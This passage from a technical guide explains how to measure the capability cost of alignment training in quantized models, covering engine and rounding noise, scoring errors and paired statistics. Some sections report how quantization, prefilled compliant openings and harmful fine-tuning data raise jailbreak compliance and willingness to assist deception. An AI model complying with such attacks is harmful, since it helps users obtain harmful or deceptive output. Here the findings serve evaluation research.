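| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

This count can only go up, because it leaves out questions that became less biased. On questions where the 16-bit models usually chose the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71% at 3 bits. Sampling alone could also produce a few stereotyped answers in a second set of runs, and the study includes no repeat 16-bit run to measure how many, though the 8-bit column suggests this noise is small. Across all questions, stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5% to 24.2% by 3 bits, while "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

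Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, gave a less consistent warning. At 4 bits it rose by 2.8% for Mistral, which had the most newly biased items, and by 10.5% for Phi. (The abstract puts the rise under 3% for all three models, which is true only of Mistral.)

The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. Rath and Maliakkal believe that quantization weakens the caution learned in instruction tuning, so that the models fall back on stereotypes from their earlier training. They did not test the models from before instruction tuning, so we can't separate a loss of alignment from a general loss of reading ability, which would also make a model miss that a question has no answer.

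Masud and Shefa used models trained on neutral number sequences as baselines. They also tested whether the size of the rounding error explained the changes in the panda preference. They computed the error that 4-bit HQQ introduced into each weight, altered it in various ways and added the altered error to the 16-bit model. This version of HQQ also rounded the output layer.

| Error added | What it shares with the real error | Panda-trained models | Neutral controls |
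|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53–56% | 17% |
| Real error | Everything | 65–72% | 18% |
| Negated error | The size and position of each error | 44–47% | 12% |
| Shuffled error, four versions | The set of errors within each group of 64 weights | 25–77% | 10–17% |

Adding the real error checks the method, and it reproduced the quantized model's result. Negating the error moves every weight the same distance from its original value, but in the opposite direction. If only the size of the error mattered, this would also have strengthened the preference, but the preference weakened. Shuffling reassigns the same errors, signs included, to different weights in the group. Which weight got which error clearly mattered, because one shuffle raised the preference to 70–77% and another cut it to about 25%.

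Masud and Shefa also added random Gaussian noise, matched only to the total size of the error in each layer. The preference fell in all three trials, by 1 to 22 points. The neutral controls received the same treatments, so their scores measure how far rounding shifts this answer in a model without the trained preference. Those scores moved much less than the scores of the panda-trained models.

The results for both HQQ and NF4 fall within the range of the four shuffles, so they don't show that HQQ strengthens trained preferences or that NF4 weakens them. With another adapter the order could easily reverse, so a team would have to test the actual file. Models trained on text that mentioned pandas openly varied less, from 36% to 58% across the same treatments.

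### Refusals and other safety behavior

Kaya used similar controls to study refusals, which are closer to what alignment training usually targets. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and its 4-bit version 34.8%. The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't simply better at spotting harm. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations instead rose from 18.0% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

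Shuffled and Gaussian errors changed these rates by up to several points in either direction, but the changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the shift, and scaling it up or down changed behavior almost in proportion. At half its real size, the error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the probabilities Llama gave to ordinary text, so a test of general quality would probably have missed the drop.

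Kaya also tested an 8-bit version of each model to see how much harmless rounding changes the results. In the test with a supplied opening, the 8-bit versions' safety labels differed from the originals' on 3% to 10% of prompts, but their overall rates didn't change significantly. A few changed refusals are therefore weak evidence of damage. The change in the overall rate is more informative, and it is useful to compare it with the change in an 8-bit version.

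Incoherent answers can also distort safety scores. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave quantized Qwen3 models harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and had another model judge the answers. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, simple 4-bit quantization raised the measured compliance rate from 56.7% to 77.6% and the share of highly repetitive answers from 3% to 42%. Much of the apparent loss of safety may be garbled text that the judge counted as compliance.

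The 4-billion-parameter model remained coherent. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with simple 4-bit quantization and fell to 11.0% with AWQ, but with 300 prompts either change could be noise. The rise on DeceptionBench, which measures willingness to go along with deceptive requests, is harder to dismiss. The score went from 42.7% to 53.7%, while the rate of following ordinary instructions fell by one point.

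Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, cites an audit of 66 quantized models in which those trained with QLoRA or another method that uses quantized weights during training had particularly poor safety scores. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* describes the same pattern in earlier research, and calls the evidence on models quantized after training inconclusive. But QLoRA involves fine-tuning as well as quantization, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. To attribute the poor scores to the 4-bit weights, a study would need to compare the QLoRA model with a 16-bit LoRA model trained on the same data.

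Le made a small comparison of this kind, using 16-bit and GPTQ versions of a Llama 2 chat model after training on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time against the 16-bit version and 83.7% against the GPTQ version, so the harmful data evidently did similar damage at both precisions. SafeLoRA, a correction that moves the adapter's weights toward a direction associated with safety, reduced both rates to 0.2%. One experiment with deliberately harmful data can't establish what happens after ordinary alignment training, but these results don't suggest that 4-bit storage was the main problem.

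### What the remedies do to the comparison

Some adapter methods avoid the second rounding. Scale-QLoRA keeps every 4-bit code unchanged and trains only the block scales, rounding them to the stored format at each step, so the merged model is identical to the one in training. On Banking77, Llama scored 93.7% both before and after merging. *QA-LoRA* does something similar for integer formats that store an offset for each group of weights. The adapter shifts all weights in a group equally, so merging changes only the offset.

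These methods make a matched baseline easy to build because the release isn't requantized and has the same codes as the untrained 4-bit model. But the measured tax is specific to that training method and may not apply to an ordinary adapter. In the *QA-LoRA* experiments with LLaMA-7B and FLAN v2, the QLoRA model scored 44.3% on MMLU before requantization and 41.4% after, while the QA-LoRA model scored 47.0%. Rounding explains 2.9 points of the 5.6-point gap between the two 4-bit models, and differences in training explain the other 2.7.

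Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Quantized Large Language Models*, suggest one reason for such differences. They argue that a QLoRA adapter fits its training data poorly because it has to both learn its task and make up for information lost in quantization. Their alternative reshapes the adapter and produces a low-precision model directly. A team that switched to this method would need to measure the alignment tax again.

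Quantizers designed to preserve alignment create a different problem. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, adjust the weights before rounding with the objective

L = KL_top(aligned, quantized) − α · KL_diff(unaligned, quantized)

The first term keeps the quantized model close to the aligned model on its most likely next tokens. The second pushes it away from the unaligned model on the tokens where the aligned and unaligned models disagree most. With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, when both terms were used, and 57.5% with the first term alone. The 16-bit aligned model scored 62.6%. MMLU scores were nearly the same, at 62.7% with both terms and 62.8% with the first term alone.

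This procedure isn't meaningful for an unaligned baseline, because the "aligned" and "unaligned" models would be the same and the second term would have no disagreement to use. A reasonable substitute is to quantize the baseline with the first term only, and to quantize the aligned model twice, once with the first term only and once with both terms. Comparing the two first-term versions gives the effect of training, and comparing the two aligned versions gives the effect of adding the safety term.

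Without a quantized baseline, the same experiment could suggest an alignment tax that isn't there. At 16 bits, alignment raised Llama's MMLU score by 4.4 points, from 63.9% to 68.3%. But the quantized aligned model scored 1.1 points lower than the unaligned model did at 16 bits.

*Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization to restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged. The repair takes less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer GPU. The quantized release can then be safer than the 16-bit model it came from, so part of the alignment happens during conversion. A team measuring the alignment tax should also score an ordinary quantized copy of the fine-tuned model, or it will count the effects of the repair as effects of fine-tuning.

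The remaining option is to train for the release format. Li and colleagues trained ordinary adapters while rounding the full weights at every step, and the models lost at most 0.2 points when merged. This works only if the release tool uses the same rounding rule as training. When they rounded toward zero instead, the merged Llama model's accuracy fell to about 0%, while the untrained base lost at most 5.7 points. They did not find a release tool that rounds this way, but such a mismatch would look like a very large alignment tax even with a matched baseline.

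A mismatch can also arise in a developer's own export software. *Lost in the BF16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) studied models whose weights can take only three values, −1, 0 and 1, times a shared scale. Training updates a more precise hidden copy of each weight, and the documented export rounds that copy to bf16 before choosing the final value. After fine-tuning Falcon-E-1B on school mathematics at a very low learning rate, this rounding undid 96.3% of the changes from zero to a nonzero value. GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.8% to 0.8% under a rule that required the trained answer format. When the scoring rule instead took the last number in each response as the answer, accuracy fell only to 47.1%, which means much of the loss was in the format the model had learned.

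At the developer's recommended learning rate, which is 160 times higher than the low rate, the export made no detectable difference. At the low rate, writing the final training values directly to the file kept accuracy within a preset margin of four points. A team can catch this kind of fault before running any benchmark by comparing the exported values with those the model used at the end of training.

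## Holding software and scoring fixed

Changing a model's precision usually means changing the software that runs it. An unmerged adapter on a 4-bit base often runs in transformers, the Hugging Face library that many teams use for training. A merged bf16 model is more likely to run in vLLM or SGLang, inference engines (programs for running trained models) built to serve many requests quickly. A GGUF file needs llama.cpp or another program that reads the format, such as Ollama. If the baseline's score comes from one engine and the aligned model's from another, the gap between them includes the effects of the engine, training and precision.

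Even within one engine, a model runs different code with an adapter than without one. *EpiLoRA* explains that engines use extra GPU programs, called kernels, to compute an unmerged adapter's contribution alongside the main multiplication.

Such mismatches are easy to miss because nothing crashes. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of adapters trained on documents, lists four errors that each produced a clean-looking result, including a mismatch in precision. The researchers trained their adapters on a 4-bit base but merged them into a bf16 base for the first fill-in-the-blank tests. Running everything on the 4-bit base lowered the main adapters' gain over the untrained model by 0.045. In the study's synthetic condition, the gain fell by 0.059 and was no longer clearly above zero.

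### How rounding changes an answer

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next.

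A GPU splits each long sum among many threads. The split affects the last digits of the result, and it depends on the number of GPUs, the batch size (how many requests the engine processes together) and the choice of kernel. Those digits can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In one bf16 example from Yuan and Li's group, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. With greedy decoding, the two runs therefore produced different words, and each continued from its own text.

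### The noise floor for one-step decisions

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (November 2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these sources of change alongside quantization on the same questions. They used two decision models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). A decision model scores a fixed list of options, such as the 77 intents in Banking77, and picks the one with the highest probability, without writing any text.

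Each configuration answered the same 2,400 questions, the first 200 from each of 12 public tasks, on one Nvidia GB10 computer. The table gives the number of answers that changed. Unlike the flip rate of Dutta and colleagues, this count includes changes from one wrong option to another.

| What changed | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, bf16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, bf16 | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
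| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp, bf16 | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM, bf16 | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
| Batch size, 1 to 8, bf16 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
| Kernel for one type of layer, bf16 | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| Quantization to 8-bit GGUF | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
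| Quantization to FP8 | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| Quantization to 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| Quantization to NVFP4 | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

The quantization rows compare each build with the bf16 model in the same engine. All four 4-bit builds clearly changed more answers than any other source. The 8-bit builds were closer to the noise, but still clearly above it in 29 of 32 comparisons. Two predictions by Blagojevich and Sunderland failed on both models: that FP8 would be indistinguishable from restart noise, and that changing the engine would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization.

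A team could make the change in the kernel row by accident. The version of transformers used here selected a kernel based on which packages were installed, without reporting which kernel it selected. Installing an unrelated package could therefore have changed 10 to 14 answers.

There is no single noise floor for an engine. In vLLM, the noisiest restart for both models was NVFP4, but the bf16 and FP8 restarts came out in opposite orders. The researchers also started Clef's NVFP4 build a third time. The second and third runs differed on 4 answers, and each differed from the first on 22. The first run had compiled its code from scratch and had worked through the full test files, which may explain the gap. A team that had compared only the second and third runs would have underestimated the noise by a factor of more than five. (The vLLM runs also handled 16 requests at a time, so restarting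 could change how the engine grouped them.)

Each of these three runs differed from the bf16 model in transformers on 137 to 139 answers. Restarting changed which close decisions differed, with hardly any effect on their number.

Noise can't simply be subtracted from a quantization effect, because changes from different sources may cancel. Clef-flash in FP8 differed from the bf16 model in vLLM on 51 answers but from the bf16 model in transformers on only 47, even though the second comparison also includes a change of engine.

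Blagojevich and Sunderland also ran every build on all 31,275 questions in the 12 tasks and compared the answers with those of the bf16 model in transformers.

| Model and format | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −0.36 points |
| Clef-flash, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −0.95 points |
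| Clef, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 points |
| Clef, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 points |

Clef's Q4_K_M build had six fewer right answers than the original, although 436 answers got worse. Changing the engine at bf16 also moved either model's accuracy by at most 0.02 points. A well-configured change of engine would therefore hardly affect an alignment tax measured with one-step answers on a test this large. But on a test of 2,400 questions, the 16 answers that changed between transformers and llama.cpp would move Clef's score by 0.67 points if they all went the same way.

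The study tested two models from one family, both without adapters, on one computer. Each answer in the study came from a single pass through the model, so we can't use its results to estimate the noise in long written answers.

### Long answers

A long answer gives rounding many chances to change a token. If each token has an independent probability q of coming out differently, the probability that an answer of T tokens diverges somewhere is

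1 − (1 − q)^T

If q, the chance of diverging at each token, is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), a 1,000-token answer diverges about 10% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 63%. Many diverging answers still reach the same conclusion, so the score changes less often than the text.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the scores of four models change across 12 configurations, using greedy decoding in vLLM. The configurations combine two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, with multiplication in bf16 and in 32-bit format (FP32).

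| Model | AIME 2024, bf16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their scores varied most. The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because this version of AIME has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was still about a point. If a team scores the baseline on one configuration and the aligned model on another, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 times as large. For the first DeepSeek model, that is 1.5 points on MATH500, as large as many reported alignment taxes.

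Over 90% of that model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere in bf16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in bf16 and converting each one to FP32 just before multiplying. Fewer than 3.4% of answers then diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. This method is a good way to compare two versions of a model, although users who run the model in bf16 will still get bf16's variation.

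The alternative is to sample several answers per question and average the scores, but a few samples may not be enough. The first DeepSeek model's average AIME score in bf16 still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations with 16 samples per problem, compared with 0.4 points with 64 samples.

Quantization may also make long runs less repeatable. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Patodiya (2026) on prefix caching, in which an engine reuses its earlier calculations when prompts begin the same way. With caching on, repeated runs diverged in 37.4% of multi-step agent tasks at 16 bits and in 82.5% with the 4-bit format Q4_K_M. With caching off, every run repeated exactly. A noise floor measured on the 16-bit model may therefore be too low for the 4-bit one.

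### When the engine shifts the score

Some differences between engines are systematic, so averaging doesn't remove them. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in transformers and in five other engines. They used 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and a batch size of one throughout. Here are the GSM8K scores of two models in transformers and four of the other engines:

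| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 84.23% | 78.47% |
| SGLang | 84.23% | 78.24% |
| llama.cpp | 84.15% | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 84.53% | 73.54% |
| Ollama | 74.30% | 61.87% |

A team that scored Llama in transformers and then scored the same weights in Ollama would measure an alignment tax of 9.9 points, even though it had not quantized the weights or trained them further.

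Pape and colleagues traced most of the large gaps to default settings. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token before the prompt, even with its own prompt formatting switched off. Removing the token raised Llama's score by 8.3 points and DeepSeek's by 7.4. Ollama also penalized repeated words by default, which harmed step-by-step reasoning. Turning the penalty off raised DeepSeek's score by 11.7 points. LMDeploy also added the extra token for DeepSeek, which lowered its score by 4.7 points.

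Rerunning the test would not have exposed these problems. Each model's GSM8K score in Ollama was identical across 12 random seeds. Repeat runs measure noise within one engine, so a team has to inspect the prompt and settings to find an error that affects every run in the same way.

Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected the defaults. Turning off prefix caching raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.5 points (seven of 198 questions) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp. No single numerical optimization consistently raised or lowered scores.

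The engine affects safety scores as well. DeepSeek's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points across engines, so a team should also keep the engine fixed when it tests what alignment training achieved.

Variation is probably greater under default settings than in the relatively careful setups that Pape's group tested. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) attributes about 39% of the benchmark variability that users see with default settings to the engine. Few readers can check for this in published work. Among 2,257 conference papers that used local models and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the engine.

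Score differences can be small when developers match the arithmetic closely. *EpiLoRA* reports scores for the same two adapters run with vLLM's standard adapter code and with its own replacement. The differences ranged from −1.0 to +1.6 points, which could be chance.

### Scoring errors that look like a tax

The program that marks the answers can also create a tax. Suppose it rejects a share e_B of the baseline's answers that are really correct, and a share e_A of the aligned model's, with both shares counted out of all test items. Then

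measured tax = true tax + (e_A − e_B)

Scoring errors cancel only if the scoring program makes them equally often for both models. Alignment training often changes how a model phrases its answers, so there is no reason to expect equal error rates.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta and colleagues first saved time by taking a model's answer to be the letter with the highest probability as its first token. But Llama often answers "(B)", and their program ignored the single tokens in its vocabulary that combine the bracket and the letter. The scored answer differed from the one Llama wrote on 6.9% of prompts for the original model, 11.6% after activation matching and 19.7% after output-token matching. One apparent effect of training, a rise in how often the model followed unfamiliar kinds of hint, came entirely from this error.

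They switched to written answers for all the main test scores. Where they still needed the faster method, they corrected it and required it to agree with the written answers on at least 97% of prompts. All 24 Llama checkpoints then passed, but 8 of 33 Gemma checkpoints failed with the version kept for Gemma.

Many benchmark programs score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to each answer option, which can produce a different score from grading its written answers. In *D2-LoRA* (2026), which proposes a new adapter design, scores from probabilities were 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than scores from written answers, depending on the adapter method. On HellaSwag the gap reached 5.6 points. If a model card used probabilities and the team grades written answers, the team could find a tax of about a point that comes from the change in scoring method.

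How strictly the program matches an answer can matter far more. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), on adapters that memorize documents, scored the same saved answers in two ways. For one kind of training data, 55.6% passed under lenient rules that gave credit for partial matches, and 41.8% passed under exact matching. The accuracy gap between questions with one-word answers and those with answers of 13 words or more also grew, from 30 points under the lenient rules to 47 under exact matching. Alignment training that makes answers longer or more hedged could therefore produce very different measured taxes under the two rules.

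*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) offers a sensible procedure. Its scoring program extracts the number after the marker that the model learned in training, or the last number in the response if no number follows the marker. The researchers ran the base model once with the same prompt, decoding and scoring program, and reported separately how many answers followed the trained format. This separates a model that can't do the arithmetic from one that just writes the result differently. The program still doesn't convert fractions or percentages, so it would mark "50%" wrong if the expected answer was 0.5.

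### Chat templates and output limits

A chat template wraps each message in tokens that mark who is speaking, and sometimes adds a standing instruction, called a system message. Two programs can apply different templates to the same model. For example, when Gupta's group reran another team's method on Llama, they used a Hugging Face template that added a short system message that the original code left out.

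If the baseline is a chat model, both models should receive the same tokens. A purely pretrained baseline is harder to test fairly, because it may not have been trained on a chat template, while the aligned model may do badly without one. In that case, the team can run both models with and without the template. If the tax appears in only one format, it depends on the prompt, and the team should report all four scores.

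Output limits can also favor one model. Gupta and colleagues originally stopped each answer after 16 tokens, which is enough for a single letter. But when the prompt contained worked examples, both models often answered every example before the real question, and the scoring program read only the first answer. The researchers raised the limit to 128 tokens for these prompts and scored the answer to the real question. The original Gemma's rate of following unfamiliar kinds of wrong hint then fell from 59.6% to 54.6%, while no trained version's rate changed by more than 3.4 points. The error had therefore made training look at least 1.6 points more effective than it was.

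Reasoning models can reach the token limit even when it is much higher. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which had a limit of 32,768 tokens, the length of the first DeepSeek model's AIME answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across configurations. If an aligned model writes longer explanations or adds warnings, more of its answers may reach the limit before giving a result. A team should count these unfinished answers separately, then raise the limit and see whether the tax shrinks.

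### Setting up the comparison

The following steps keep the software and scoring the same and measure the noise that remains.

1. Run every model in one engine and one version of it, with the same hardware, batch size, caching and kernels. If the release format works in only one engine, convert the 16-bit models to a format that the engine can read. Blagojevich and Sunderland did this by making a bf16 GGUF file for llama.cpp.
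2. Apply the chat template outside the engine and check which tokens the engine actually receives. Set the repetition penalty, temperature and output limit explicitly.
3. Score all the answers with one program. Read a sample of the answers it marks wrong for each model, and report formatting failures and cut-off answers separately.
4. Start the same unchanged model at least three times, run the full test each time and compare every pair of runs. Do this for the baseline and the aligned model at each precision, and use the largest difference as the noise floor.
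5. Load an adapter whose update is zero and check that it reproduces the base model.

The repeat runs need not take much compute for short answers, since 2,400 questions were enough to separate 4-bit effects from noise in the decision models. For long answers, the team should also record how much the total score varies between runs, because much of the text may change without affecting the score.

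A new LoRA adapter is suitable for the zero-update check because its B matrix starts as zeros. Gupta's group used one when they tested whether further training would undo their results. Before the first training step, the model with the new adapter had to reproduce their earlier first-token results exactly. If the engine itself is noisy, the results needn't match exactly, but they should differ by no more than the noise floor. A larger gap suggests that the adapter code, the template or the base model differs.

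This check can't detect an adapter that is applied at half strength or to too few matrices, because the update it tests is zero either way. Comparing next-token probabilities between the training and serving software, as described earlier, can catch those faults.

For a requantized release, the zero update should go through the whole conversion, as in the gpt-oss-120B test described earlier. That test changed nothing in MXFP4, but Li and colleagues report that the same kind of control in the finer NVFP4 format produced a change they have not explained.

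The team should also confirm that the adapter belongs to the base it runs on. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) compares the base named in an adapter's configuration file with the one in use. Two of the four public adapters the researchers considered for a version of Mistral 7B failed because they were trained on a different minor version of the model. Both contained substantial updates, so a check only for empty adapters would have passed them. In another of the study's tests, using the wrong base accounted for a 12.4-point difference.

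Finally, the report should give the noise floor beside each precision effect and identify which source of noise set that floor. Clef's NVFP4 build changed 136 answers, 6.2 times the largest difference between restarts, which was 22. Its 8-bit GGUF build changed 25, or 1.1 times that difference. The second ratio is a little misleading because the 22 came from NVFP4 in vLLM, while the GGUF build ran in llama.cpp, where restarting changed no answers. When the matching floor is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the report should give both counts instead.

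## Choosing the test items and the statistics

Even when two models share a precision, an engine and a scoring program, the measured tax varies somewhat with the sample of questions. The likely error depends on the number of questions and on how often the two models disagree, so a team can estimate it before the full test, once it has decided which versions to score.

### Three budgets

| Budget | Versions to score | What the scores can establish | What they leave open |
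|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Baseline and aligned model, both at the deployed precision and in the same format | The training effect in that form | The precision effect, and whether the tax is the same at another precision |
| Four | Baseline and aligned model, each at 4 and 16 bits | Both training effects, both precision effects and the interaction | How much training survives requantization, and whether the alignment data or fine-tuning in general caused the loss |
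| Eight | The same four, both models in the release format, and an adapter trained on neutral data at 4 and 16 bits | The tax in the release, and the part of the tax specific to the alignment data | How much the result varies between training runs |

With any budget, the team should also test the trained behavior, as described earlier.

The neutral adapter splits the tax in two. If N is its score at the same precision as the other two models, then

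B − A = (B − N) + (N − A)

The first part is the drop in score from fine-tuning on any data, and the second is the further drop from this alignment data. In the earlier four-score example, the 4-bit baseline scored 63.8% and the aligned model 63.0%. If a neutral adapter scored 63.5%, fine-tuning in general would account for 0.3 points of the tax and the alignment data for 0.5.

The neutral data should resemble the alignment data except in what it trains the model to do. This worked well in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which trained adapters on narrow sets of harmful answers to see whether the models then misbehaved more widely. Nearly every set had a matched control with the same prompts, subject and format but harmless answers. Misbehavior rose by 0.233 on average after the harmful training and fell by 0.023 across the 104 control adapters.

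One control, trained on secure code, raised misbehavior by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. A team therefore has to score its neutral adapter rather than assume it changes nothing. An exactly matched control is hard to build for refusal training, because pairing the same harmful prompts with helpful answers would teach the model to comply. Ordinary requests with answers of similar length are a workable substitute.

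*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) crosses harmful and harmless training data with two starting models, one pretrained and one instruction-tuned. A team could use the same design, varying precision instead of the starting model, to test whether the capability loss from the alignment data itself differs between 4 and 16 bits.

### Comparing the models question by question

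Suppose both models answer the same n questions. Let b be the number that only the baseline gets right, and c the number that only the aligned model gets right. The tax is (b − c)/n, and the questions on which both succeed or both fail drop out. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether b and c differ by more than they would if a coin toss had decided each disagreement:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

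A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. When there are only a few dozen disagreements, the team should replace this approximation with an exact binomial test. The standard error of the tax, as a fraction of all the questions, is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

and the 95% interval is the tax plus or minus 1.96 SE.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired calculation, which takes the difference between the two scores on each question. Models tend to agree on which questions are hard, and that shared difficulty cancels in the difference. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions discards this information.

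In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions, then ran it again with its attention calculations and their stored results in 8 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points with a paired standard error of 0.19, which is strong evidence of a real loss. Without pairing, the standard error would be about 0.44 points, and the loss would no longer be significant.

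Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they want to know only whether a compressed model got worse. A two-sided test is better for measuring an alignment tax, because training can also raise a score.

### How small a tax the test can find

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* turns this arithmetic into a planning rule:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(disagreement rate / number of items)

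The disagreement rate is (b + c)/n. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size. With 10% disagreement, 500 items are enough to detect an effect of about 4 percentage points. The table gives the number of items needed for smaller effects.

| Disagreement rate | To detect 3 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
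| 5% | 436 | 3,920 | 15,680 |
| 10% | 871 | 7,840 | 31,360 |
| 20% | 1,742 | 15,680 | 62,720 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many items. The paper's NF4 losses of 0.4 to 0.8 points, mentioned earlier, were each measured on 500 questions, which is far too few to distinguish any one of them from zero.

The minimum detectable effect is a planning figure, not a threshold for significance. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, a test can still detect smaller effects, but it misses them more often.

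The formula needs a disagreement rate, and the 10% is only an assumption. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured the rate in 1,707 comparisons between quantized models and their originals. The median was 4.8% on GPQA, 7.7% on GSM8K and 14.0% on MMLU. GPQA needs fewer questions than MMLU for the same precision, even though it is the harder test, because quantization changes fewer of its results. But GPQA has only a few hundred questions, and with 198 of them and 4.8% disagreement, the minimum detectable effect is 4.4 points. The full GSM8K test, with 1,319 questions, can detect an effect of about 2.1 points at its median rate.

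These rates are for quantization. Alignment training may change more answers, so a team should measure the rate with its own two models on a few hundred questions. A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate, so it is safer to plan with the upper end of its 95% interval.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving compute by dropping questions whose outcomes rarely change. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times with random sampling on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and 5,604 had the same outcome every time. The remaining questions included 86% of those on which a 4-bit version later gained or lost a right answer. Dropping questions is riskier when measuring an alignment tax, since training might change answers that were stable before. It also inflates the loss in percentage points, because the same net number of lost answers is divided by fewer questions.

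Measuring the interaction takes more test items than measuring either training effect. If the errors in the two training effects are independent, their variances add. When the disagreement rate is the same at both precisions, the variance doubles, so the team needs twice as many items to detect an effect of the same size. At 10% disagreement, detecting a 1-point interaction takes about 15,680 items.

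The errors are probably not independent, because the same questions appear at both precisions and training is likely to change many of the same answers. The team can allow for this by scoring each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, calculating the interaction for each question, and taking the standard error of the mean of those values. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, measuring the interaction takes no more items than measuring a single training effect.

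### The four scores with 8,000 questions

Suppose that the four scores in the earlier example came from a test of 8,000 questions. At 4 bits, the aligned model gets 352 questions wrong that the baseline got right, and 288 right that the baseline got wrong. The tax is 64/8,000, or 0.8 points, and the disagreement rate is 640/8,000, or 8%. Then

z = 64/√640 ≈ 2.5

The paired standard error is about 0.32 points, so the 95% interval for the loss is about 0.2 to 1.4 points. Training almost certainly lowered the score, but the loss could be negligible or substantial. An unpaired calculation from the two percentages gives an interval of −0.7 to 2.3, which includes zero, so it would not have detected the tax.

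The minimum detectable effect for this test is 0.89 points, slightly more than the measured tax. If the true tax is 0.8 points, about 7 in 10 such tests would give a significant result.

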